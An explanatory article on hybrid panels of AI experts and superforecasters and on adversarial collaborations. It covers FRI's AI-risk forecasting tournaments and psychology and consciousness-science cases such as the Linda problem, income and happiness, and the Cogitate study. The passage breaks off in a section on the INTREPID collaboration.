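# Hybrid panels and adversarial collaborations between AI experts and trained forecasters

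## Experts, forecasters and the ways of pairing them

A hybrid panel is a group of subject specialists and trained generalist forecasters who answer the same questions about the future, with or without discussing them. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would count for each side, then gather or forecast that evidence together. Since 2022, researchers have applied both methods to artificial intelligence, mostly to ask how fast it will advance and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose work grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of prediction, has run the main exercises.

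FRI held the first of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists or superforecasters, generalists with outstanding scores in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the likelihood of threats to humanity, argued in teams and revised their estimates. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that the median superforecaster's final forecast of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the median AI expert's was 3%, about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

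People who reason alike and pool what they know should end up closer together than they began. If experts and forecasters don't, perhaps each group had little to tell the other, or perhaps they gave the same facts very different weight. Either way, the reader has two estimates and no obvious way to choose between them. A first step is to see who produced each one.

### The two groups

The word "superforecaster" comes from a contest that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical events, from oil prices to changes of government. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers online, scored them, and picked out the top 2% after the first year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting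 Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers selected 60 people, five from each condition of the project's experiments, and placed them in five elite teams of 12. In the second year these teams beat every other group by a wide margin.

The 60 superforecasters did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if their high finish in the first had been luck. Some of the experts whom the project consulted had predicted that they would fall back. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) leaves open whether some of these talented people's success was due to their favourable setting. They worked with each other and knew their title, and nobody had tested how well ordinary forecasters would do with an equally flattering label.

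The superforecasters' track record also covers only short periods. Questions in the first two years of the contest stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. A typical one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports that the IARPA questions typically resolved within 12 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which released the 2022 results, credited superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons", and a reader of the full report explained that this meant zero to two years. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 looks 78 years ahead. Hadshar concedes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to that range, to technical fields such as AI, or to unprecedented events.

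In these studies, a domain expert is a participant chosen for knowledge of the subject, regardless of forecasting record. The studies have selected experts in different ways, so "AI experts" refers to a different group in each. For the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. For a smaller study in 2023, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism movement referred the experts who were worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), draws on AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

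Recruitment matters because people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on AI risk than people who think the danger is negligible. According to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quoted under FRI's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The movement has long treated existential risk as a priority, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect their different social circles.

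AI experts know which technical obstacles are fundamental and which ones a laboratory is about to overcome. But Tetlock's earlier research, published in 2005, counts against them. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly on politics and economics, and found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to outperform simple statistical models. He had promised them anonymity to get them to take part, and they were not competing. Tetlock and colleagues warn that this design did not push anyone to perform at their best, so the study is weak evidence about what experts can do when they know their predictions are being scored.

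Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy and a habit of starting from how often similar things have happened. For a technology without close precedents, much depends on which things they treat as similar, and it is not obvious that skill at choosing them for elections transfers to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate on the tournament questions that had resolved by then.

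### Forecasts, scores and averages

All these exercises ask for numerical probabilities, because words hide disagreement. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the Bay of Pigs invasion as an example. The US joint chiefs of staff put its chance of success at roughly 30% and wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean a higher probability.

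Each forecasting question needs resolution rules, which state in writing what will count as a yes and by what date. In the 2022 tournament, "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. The experts' median was thus less than six times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for extinction. The 2023 study instead asked about "existential catastrophe", which includes extinction and any collapse of population or output lasting at least a million years, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022.

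Researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. Many papers also add the squared error on the "no" side, which doubles the score on every yes-or-no question. On that doubled scale, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that, for questions open at least a month, superforecasters averaged 0.25 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.07 on those made in its last. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 in the first week and 0.26 in the last.

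The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a person believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot control the last term. The first term is smallest when q equals p, so a forecast above or below p makes the expected score worse.

Brier scores are nearly useless for settling the dispute about 2100. If AI causes extinction, hardly anyone will be left to calculate them. If it does not, a forecast of 0.38% will score 0.000014 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009, a difference far smaller than the noise in any ordinary set of questions.

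An aggregate is one forecast computed from many. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%, their median (the middle value) is 0.4%, while their mean is 6.7%, almost all of it due to one person. FRI reports medians for this reason, but a median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, which loses useful information if the outlier knows something the others don't. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe more elaborate methods from the Good Judgment Project, which gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. The size of each group also affects the aggregate. On the extinction question, 88 superforecasters answered but only 29 AI experts, so a single median over all of them would be close to the superforecasters' view and hardly a compromise between the two groups.

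A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event on the assumption that another has happened. To be consistent, a person's unconditional forecast must equal the average of their forecasts with and without the other event, weighted by the chance of each case. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give an example in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A participant puts existential catastrophe at 25% and gives a nearer event a 20% chance. The participant would drop to 6.2% if the nearer event occurs and rise to 29.7% if it does not, and 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% gives 25%. A consistent forecaster who expects to change their forecast therefore cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

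Conditional forecasts help to locate the source of a disagreement. After the 2022 tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the medians fell from about nine to six, while the gap in percentage points grew. Different expectations about when such AI will arrive therefore seem to explain only a little of the dispute. The comparison is rough, because only about twenty experts answered and the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction.

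### Three ways to pair them

The simplest arrangement puts the same questions to both groups and keeps them apart. Neither group can influence the other, so the difference between their medians is a clean measure of their disagreement. Once the questions resolve, the scores show which group was closer. The organisers can also repeat the exercise to track trends. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, compares this use of forecasts to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. He argues that people who debate AI policy rarely state the probability they start from, and that published forecasts let them say whether their own estimate is higher or lower, even if both groups turn out to be wrong.

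Separate answers show little about why the groups disagree. The groups may have deeply different outlooks, or one may be unaware of a fact that it would quickly accept.

A mixed team that deliberates can bring such facts out. The 2022 call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered to team up superforecasters with subject experts who would write explanations good enough to change other people's views. The Good Judgment Project gave reason to expect this to work. It had randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in online teams of roughly 10 to 15, and the teams were more accurate in each of four years. However, those teams worked on questions that closed within months, everyone received a score, and presumably few members had careers that depended on the answers.

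The organisers record each forecast before and after discussion, so they can see whether anyone changed their forecast, but it is harder to establish why. News keeps arriving over several months, and without a comparison group of people working alone, nobody can separate its effect from that of a teammate's argument. Members may also drift toward the team's most common answer to save effort. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues cite evidence that groups tend to neglect information that only one member holds, which is what an expert is there to supply. Discussion also means that members' errors are no longer independent, so agreement among five teammates is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who have never talked. Collecting separate forecasts first gives the organisers a set unaffected by discussion, but it does not solve this problem for the final forecasts.

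Organisers of an adversarial collaboration choose participants because they disagree. FRI's 2023 study brought together 11 "skeptics", who put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 very low, and 11 "concerned" participants, who put it high. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a participant's forecast of that risk. Tetlock and colleagues had proposed in 2014 that rival scientific camps use forecasting tournaments, with each camp staking its reputation on the results in advance. They expected people to be more careful if they could soon be shown wrong. Forecasts about 2100 can't be tested soon, so the 2023 participants looked mainly for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

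This design is the best of the three for finding out what a dispute depends on and whether each side can state the other's case. It is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe, because the organisers recruited only 22 people, from the extremes of opinion. The camps did not exactly match the professions. Nine skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, while everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert. A difference between the camps could come from forecasting training, knowledge of AI or the opinions the organisers picked them for.

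### The main AI exercises, 2022 to 2026

- June to October 2022: 169 superforecasters and experts take part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.
- April and May 2023: 22 skeptics and concerned participants spend eight weeks on the adversarial collaboration about AI risk.
- July 2025: the Forecasting Research Institute publishes forecasts by experts and skilled generalists of the biosecurity risks from large language models.
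- Summer 2025: LEAP begins its first wave of questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.
- September 2025: FRI publishes accuracy scores for the 38 tournament questions resolved so far.
- November 2025: FRI presents the panel, planned to run for three years, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.
- June 2026: FRI publishes the panel's eighth wave, the first to repeat an earlier question, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

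## Adversarial collaboration in psychology

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk took its method from psychology, where researchers had used it on disputes that an experiment could test. When the two sides design the test together, it is harder for the loser to call it unfair. Psychologists who doubt a colleague's finding usually publish a critique instead, the colleague replies, and the critic responds. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Daniel Kahneman calls this "angry science" and says he hated it so much that he stopped answering hostile papers. In his experience, critics refute the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side's position and then declare the whole position destroyed.

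### A dispute over goal setting

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people try harder to reach a goal if they helped set it. Erez's experiments indicated that they do, but in Latham's, people who were simply given a goal did about as well. The two planned new experiments together and asked a colleague, Edwin Locke, to mediate.

*It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how Erez and Latham read each other's studies and, with Locke present, listed differences that might explain the results. Erez had worked in Israel, Latham in the United States and Canada. Her participants discussed their goals in groups of five or six, while his dealt only with a supervisor or experimenter. Half of hers had set their own goals before receiving new ones, and Latham thought her tasks were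 less important than his. Latham thanked participants, told them who had hired him and described the goal as "difficult but attainable", whereas Erez told them what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

Latham and Erez each designed two experiments, and research assistants ran them. The disagreement came mainly from differences in the instructions. People who were assigned a goal with a friendly explanation did as well as people who had helped choose theirs. Participation had looked powerful in Erez's studies largely because the other participants were curtly told what their goal was. Culture and group discussion made little or no difference. The 1988 joint article disclosed the experimenters' mistakes and ended with separate comments from all three, who still disagreed on some points.

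The two sides' earlier results differed because of a detail of procedure, not because either side's results were wrong. They found the detail by comparing their materials. Adversarial collaboration is well suited to a dispute like this because both sides can accept the answer without conceding much.

### Kahneman's protocol

Kahneman arrived at the idea independently, after a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an effect they were studying. He designed an experiment, and she agreed beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result matched his prediction, but within minutes she had a plausible explanation of why it fitted her view after all. When she designed a test of his theory, the result went against him, and he also found a way to reconcile it with his view.

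He called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory and struggle to think of the extra assumption that would let it survive an unwelcome result, so they concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, it is much easier to work backward to a slightly amended theory. On this account, people who go back on their word are sincere, and they think their only mistake was agreeing that the experiment would prove anything.

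Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol meant to cope with this. They presented the method as new, but Locke then told them about the 1988 article, and they apologised to its authors in an *Erratum* (2001).

Their own dispute concerned a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women like Linda fit each description. Where it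 persisted, he attributed it to the word "and". For example, "We invited friends and colleagues" can include people who are only one or the other, and a participant who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" that way is right to give it the higher number.

The protocol's first suggestion is to propose joint research when tempted to write a critique. The sides then have to reduce their disagreement to a testable claim, which took Hertwig and Kahneman some negotiation. Hertwig had already found that the error vanished with the wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman replied that using "who are" practically amounted to telling participants how to read the phrase. They settled on "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the error, and Kahneman disagreed.

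Agreeing on a measure can be the longest part of an adversarial collaboration. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives or political extremists hold their beliefs most rigidly, or whether no group does. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier studies, and each adversary rated them all separately. The only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence against it. The team chose not to set in advance how large a difference would matter. The differences were tiny, about a twentieth of a standard deviation between conservatives and liberals, so each camp still had to decide whether the result supported or undermined its view.

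Before collecting data, each side should say which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret results that went against it. A neutral arbiter writes this down to prevent later arguments about what anyone had promised. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter in the Linda study. Under the protocol, the arbiter also controls the data, settles disputes about design, has the casting vote on where to publish, and may publish with one side alone if the other withdraws. Large projects divide these duties. A moderator with no first-authored work supporting any of the three positions did all the analysis for Bowes and colleagues. In recent tests of theories of consciousness, neutral laboratories collect the data.

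The protocol also asks both sides to accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and gives each side one more experiment. Whoever dislikes a result therefore has to turn the objection into a new test. In the Linda study, separate groups of students each estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted a single description. The first experiment also asked them about an unrelated category, high school teachers. Hertwig suspected that such filler items distorted the answers, so the second experiment had none. Kahneman thought that comparison with other categories made people judge by resemblance, so the third had five filler items.

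| Average estimate out of 100 | First experiment, one filler | Second (Hertwig's), no filler | Third (Kahneman's), five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Phrase joined with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Phrase joined with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, both phrases produced the error, and so did "who are", which both men had expected to prevent it. Each man then got the result he wanted on "and are" from the experiment he had proposed. Had either worked alone, he could have published his result as clear support for his view. Kahneman later argued that researchers, without noticing, choose designs likely to favour their own theory, and these later experiments are a good example.

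The last step is a joint article, in which the arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side adds its own interpretation within a fixed length. Hertwig pointed out that the fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the estimate for "and are", so a researcher could make the error appear or vanish by choosing fillers. Kahneman argued that people who see one item alone pay closer attention to its wording. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people do not always judge by resemblance.

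They still disagreed on the main point, and later evidence has mostly favoured Kahneman. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people. It found the error for Linda and no support for the idea that the word "and" caused it. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes the outcome as mixed because the error did not appear for a second character, James.

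### Income and happiness

Kahneman's best-known adversarial collaboration began with two large studies that seemed to contradict each other. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey in which Americans answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt happy or worried for much of it. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year, but not beyond that. Newspapers and books repeated the figure for years, although it was only the midpoint of a survey category of $60,000 to $90,000.

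Matthew Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (2021), he reported that happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, with no plateau. Each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness, and the line was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

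Killingsworth and Kahneman, with Mellers as facilitator, looked for an explanation that would fit both findings. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that they started from the points they agreed on. Both studies had tried to measure the same thing, and they accepted that Killingsworth's method was better and that his straight line was correct for the average. They also agreed that Kahneman and Deaton's plateau was real and should appear in any adequate data, including Killingsworth's. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority.

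To check, they ranked the people in each income band by happiness and compared the same percentiles across bands. After adjusting for inflation, they expected the plateau to start at about $100,000. At the 15th percentile, the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 below that level and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th, it became steeper above $100,000, which nobody had predicted. The flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest roughly cancelled out, so average happiness rose in a straight line with log income.

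They also identified each side's error. At high incomes, the Gallup answers about positive feelings averaged 89% of the maximum score. Questions that nearly everyone answers the same way can identify unhappy people but can't distinguish contented people from delighted ones, just as a test that most elderly patients pass easily can detect dementia but can't measure differences in normal intelligence. Kahneman and Deaton had therefore measured unhappiness but described it as happiness. Killingsworth had looked only at average happiness and had not checked whether its spread changed with income.

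Kahneman therefore gave up the claim that the plateau applied to people in general and kept it for the least happy 15 to 20%. Killingsworth kept his straight line as a description of the average, but had to accept that he had missed a plateau within it. Kahneman conceded more, since the popular version of his finding was about everyone. Deaton did not take part, and the article includes a note that readers should not assume he agrees.

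The case is slightly weaker as evidence because it departs from the 2001 protocol. Killingsworth analysed the data himself, whereas the protocol would have given them to Mellers, and the team collected no new data. The effects are also small. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between households earning $15,000 and $250,000. Still, two researchers with reputations at stake agreed in print on where each had been mistaken, which was easier because the data they needed already existed.

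### Whether participants change their minds

Success stories are weak evidence of how often adversarial collaboration changes anyone's mind. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) searched for adversarial collaborations that had produced new empirical findings and contacted all 87 people involved in 18 of them. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects took part, most by questionnaire and the rest by interview.

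Of the 29 respondents, roughly ten (34%) said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, seven (24%) said that neither had, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers coded as complicated. One person who reported a change had discovered that the team's own choice of analysis had partly caused its clash with the rival model. Some of the complicated answers described learning when each side's theory holds. One respondent rejected the question, arguing that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

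None of the 29 said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their adversary had not changed their views enough. If everyone had judged the results fairly, some should have said that their opponent did better. People whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, and many results were probably too mixed to favour either side. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said that the results had not warranted it. These explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole pattern, given how readily Kahneman and Treisman explained away results they had agreed would count against them.

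Participants liked the method, although most found it harder than an ordinary project. They most often reported no personal conflict, and nobody rated the resulting work below their other research. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances.

These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who replied came from a project that had ended in publication or was close to it, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered. Tetlock and Clark also advocate the method and co-authored one of the projects on the list. Unlike the forecasting exercises, the survey did not measure beliefs before and after, so the answers rely on memory.

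The results would not have surprised Kahneman, who believed that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters." He defended the method because it could influence its audience even if the participants held firm. His example was behavioural priming, including a famous study in which people who had been made to think of old age walked more slowly. Other researchers failed to reproduce such results. The priming researchers never conceded, but students learned that it was unwise to stake a career on the subject, and the field died out. Kahneman publicly retracted a chapter he had written about priming, but he could not name any important opinion of his own that had changed as a result.

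The method remains rare, and academic incentives are one likely reason. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* attributes entrenched positions to a system that rewards novelty and discourages researchers from publishing null results. An adversarial collaboration takes more work than a solo study and tends to reach a qualified conclusion, which is harder to publish.

### Help from language models

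Some of that extra work is clerical, and a recent collaboration on a dispute about how people judge the size of minorities used large language models for part of it. In a 2022 experiment, Rasha Kardosh and colleagues showed White Americans displays of Black and White faces and asked for the proportion of each. Viewers overestimated whichever group was smaller, and did so more when that group was Black. The researchers concluded that knowing a group is a minority in society adds to the error. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) attribute the basic effect to attention and memory, which give extra weight to anything rare.

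The critics thought the extra error came from brightness, because dark faces stand out more than light ones against a white background. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues repeated the experiment with white and black backgrounds and found that the pattern depended on the background (*No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, 2022). They then replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs, which carry no social meaning, and got a similar pattern.

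Both camps then joined the project that Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026. Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them to show where the camps really disagreed, and drafted experimental designs. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments, which they preregistered. They varied the ethnicity of the minority in the display and the ethnic make-up of the communities where participants lived, so that the same faces could belong to a local minority for some participants but not for others.

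People again overestimated minorities, and did so more when the smaller group in the display was also a minority in their own community. This supports the original claim against the critics, since brightness alone would not explain why the estimates depend on where the viewer lives. After seeing the results, the two camps reported more similar confidence in the key hypotheses than before. Language models may have made the process cheaper and seem fairer, but the study had no comparison group working without them. The new data are at least as likely as the models to have brought the camps closer. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) goes further and has language models act for the rival theories, so far only in simulation.

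### What the method needs

Participants in past projects recommend choosing an adversary carefully, finding an arbiter both sides trust, and writing down every prediction. The sides also need to be arguing about the same thing. Kahneman and Hertwig could test a disagreement about the words "and are", whereas they could have argued indefinitely about whether people are rational.

Above all, adversarial collaborators need a test they can run soon. The 2001 protocol requires deadlines because delay breeds discord, and it uses follow-up experiments to address the excuses that each result produces. Hertwig and Kahneman needed three experiments to learn that the filler items mattered. Collaborators testing forecasts about 2100 would have to wait decades for a result and could not repeat the test with a better design.

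Kahneman's work with Gary Klein is a closer precedent for the debate about AI. Klein was a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They did no experiments together, but after six or seven years of discussion they agreed on three conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust. They became close friends, though their attitudes toward experts remained opposed.

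The participants in the 2023 study of AI risk had eight weeks and made conditional forecasts instead of running an experiment. These forecasts serve the same purpose as the protocol's recorded predictions, but they are no more binding. A participant may sincerely expect an event to double their estimate of the risk, then find a reason why it doesn't count after it happens.

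## Adversarial collaboration in consciousness science

In 2018, a group of neuroscientists called the Cogitate Consortium began planning a contest between two leading theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. To prevent either side from explaining away failed predictions, researchers who favoured neither theory worked with proponents of both to decide what each theory predicted, which results would count as failures and how they would interpret them. They wrote this down before the main analysis. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Each theory failed one of its most important tests, but neither side abandoned its theory.

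### The two theories and their predictions

Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory. On their view, a person consciously sees a face when a network centred on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies information about the face and broadcasts it widely. They call this amplification "ignition".

Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, who developed integrated information theory (IIT), start from experience. An experience is detailed yet unified, so they ask what kind of physical network could have both properties. Their answer is a network whose parts influence one another so thoroughly that dividing it would lose something. They measure this with a quantity called phi. They think phi is probably highest toward the back of the cortex, where dense local connections form a kind of grid, and that consciousness does not require the prefrontal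 cortex.

The core of either theory is hard to test directly, so the consortium tested each side's predictions about what would be seen in the brain, and where. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including Dehaene and Tononi, set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
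|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | One short prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back of the cortex, for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly |

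### The experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 people watched a stream of clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, people had to spot two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters were visible but irrelevant to the task. This let the researchers separate brain activity related to seeing a picture from activity related to doing the task. They measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people, magnetic fields in 102, and electrical activity in 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

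Neutral teams were supposed to collect and analyse all the data, but the separation was not quite complete. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's own history of the project, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as head of the Wisconsin site, which recorded from patients, though other people analysed those recordings.

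The results on the first question mostly favored IIT. An algorithm could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the cortex and about 70% using prefrontal electrodes. Guessing would give 50%, so both sides could claim that result. However, the algorithm could tell which way a face was turned from the electrodes at the back but not from the prefrontal ones. Magnetic recordings of the prefrontal cortex gave 35% accuracy on this task, against 33% for guessing, and even that signal may have leaked in from elsewhere. Prefrontal activity also did not reveal which particular face or object a person was looking at. The participants plainly saw these details, so if prefrontal broadcasting makes information conscious, prefrontal activity should have contained some trace of them.

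On the second question, 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was on the screen. That was enough for IIT to pass, although information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still visible. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis was probably sensitive enough to detect that pattern, because it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas.

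The agreed measure of synchrony supported neither theory. Areas specialised for faces and objects synchronised with early visual areas, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at lower frequencies than IIT's proponents had predicted. The electrodes showed no synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the period that mattered for the workspace theory. The researchers then tried a second measure and found brief prefrontal links at about the right time, but they had not planned to use this measure as a test, so the support is weaker than a planned test would have given. Electrode coverage was also uneven, with 472 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex and only 12 in the early visual areas on which IIT's prediction depended.

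Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the lack of sustained synchrony was the most direct challenge to IIT, and that the missing second burst was the most serious challenge to the workspace theory. They declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence.

### How the proponents explained the failures

IIT's proponents said the results supported their main claim, that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They counted two of their three predictions as confirmed and offered several explanations for why the third was not. They said the early visual areas had too few electrodes and the consortium had loosened its registered rule for choosing which electrodes to analyse. Tiny eye movements might also have shifted the image onto different cells partway through, or the proponents might have been right about synchrony but wrong about its frequency.

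Some of these explanations are better than others. The consortium acknowledged the shortage of electrodes, but reported that applying the stricter rule gave similar results. Changing the frequency does not help much either, because the low-frequency synchrony ended within 0.75 seconds, while the pictures in that analysis lasted at least a second. IIT's proponents hope that denser recordings in animals will settle the matter. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests in monkeys and mice, and its authors include supporters of both theories. Kahneman's protocol calls for follow-up experiments of this kind.

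Workspace proponents have also published their own reading of the data. They could argue that people waiting for a target barely notice an irrelevant picture disappearing, so the workspace had nothing new to broadcast. Ferrante and colleagues regard the change to a blank screen as a clear change in experience, which the workspace should have registered somehow.

Other researchers questioned whether the experiment had tested the theories. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature* in July 2023, objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience. The critics pointed out that if every system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious. They also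 said that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. The critics set out their case at greater length in March 2025, and Tononi and his colleagues replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact".

Lau had a stake in the dispute. He has his own theory of consciousness, and Ferrante and colleagues cite an article he co-wrote as an example of a view that the weak prefrontal results also challenge. It is also odd to call a theory unscientific just after its proponents have named a result that would count against it and then got that result. But the critics were right about the fundamental claims. The failed prediction concerned synchrony between particular brain areas, so Tononi could revise his account of which areas matter, or how they interact, and keep everything he says about phi. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists on either side could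 do this.

Joel Snyder, another of the critics, complained that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that if several theories imply that the prefrontal cortex carries the content of experience, evidence against that idea counts against all of them and does not help anyone choose among them. They note that the experiment did not reduce the number of live theories. A 2021 survey had counted 29.

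### INTREPID and auxiliary assumptions

A separate collaboration, INTREPID, compares IIT with two other theories. Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism belongs to a family of theories in which the brain continually predicts its sensory input. Karl Friston's active inference adds that people act to reduce their uncertainty, for example by moving their eyes or shifting their attention. Applied to consciousness, it implies that what a person sees can change only if they take such an action.

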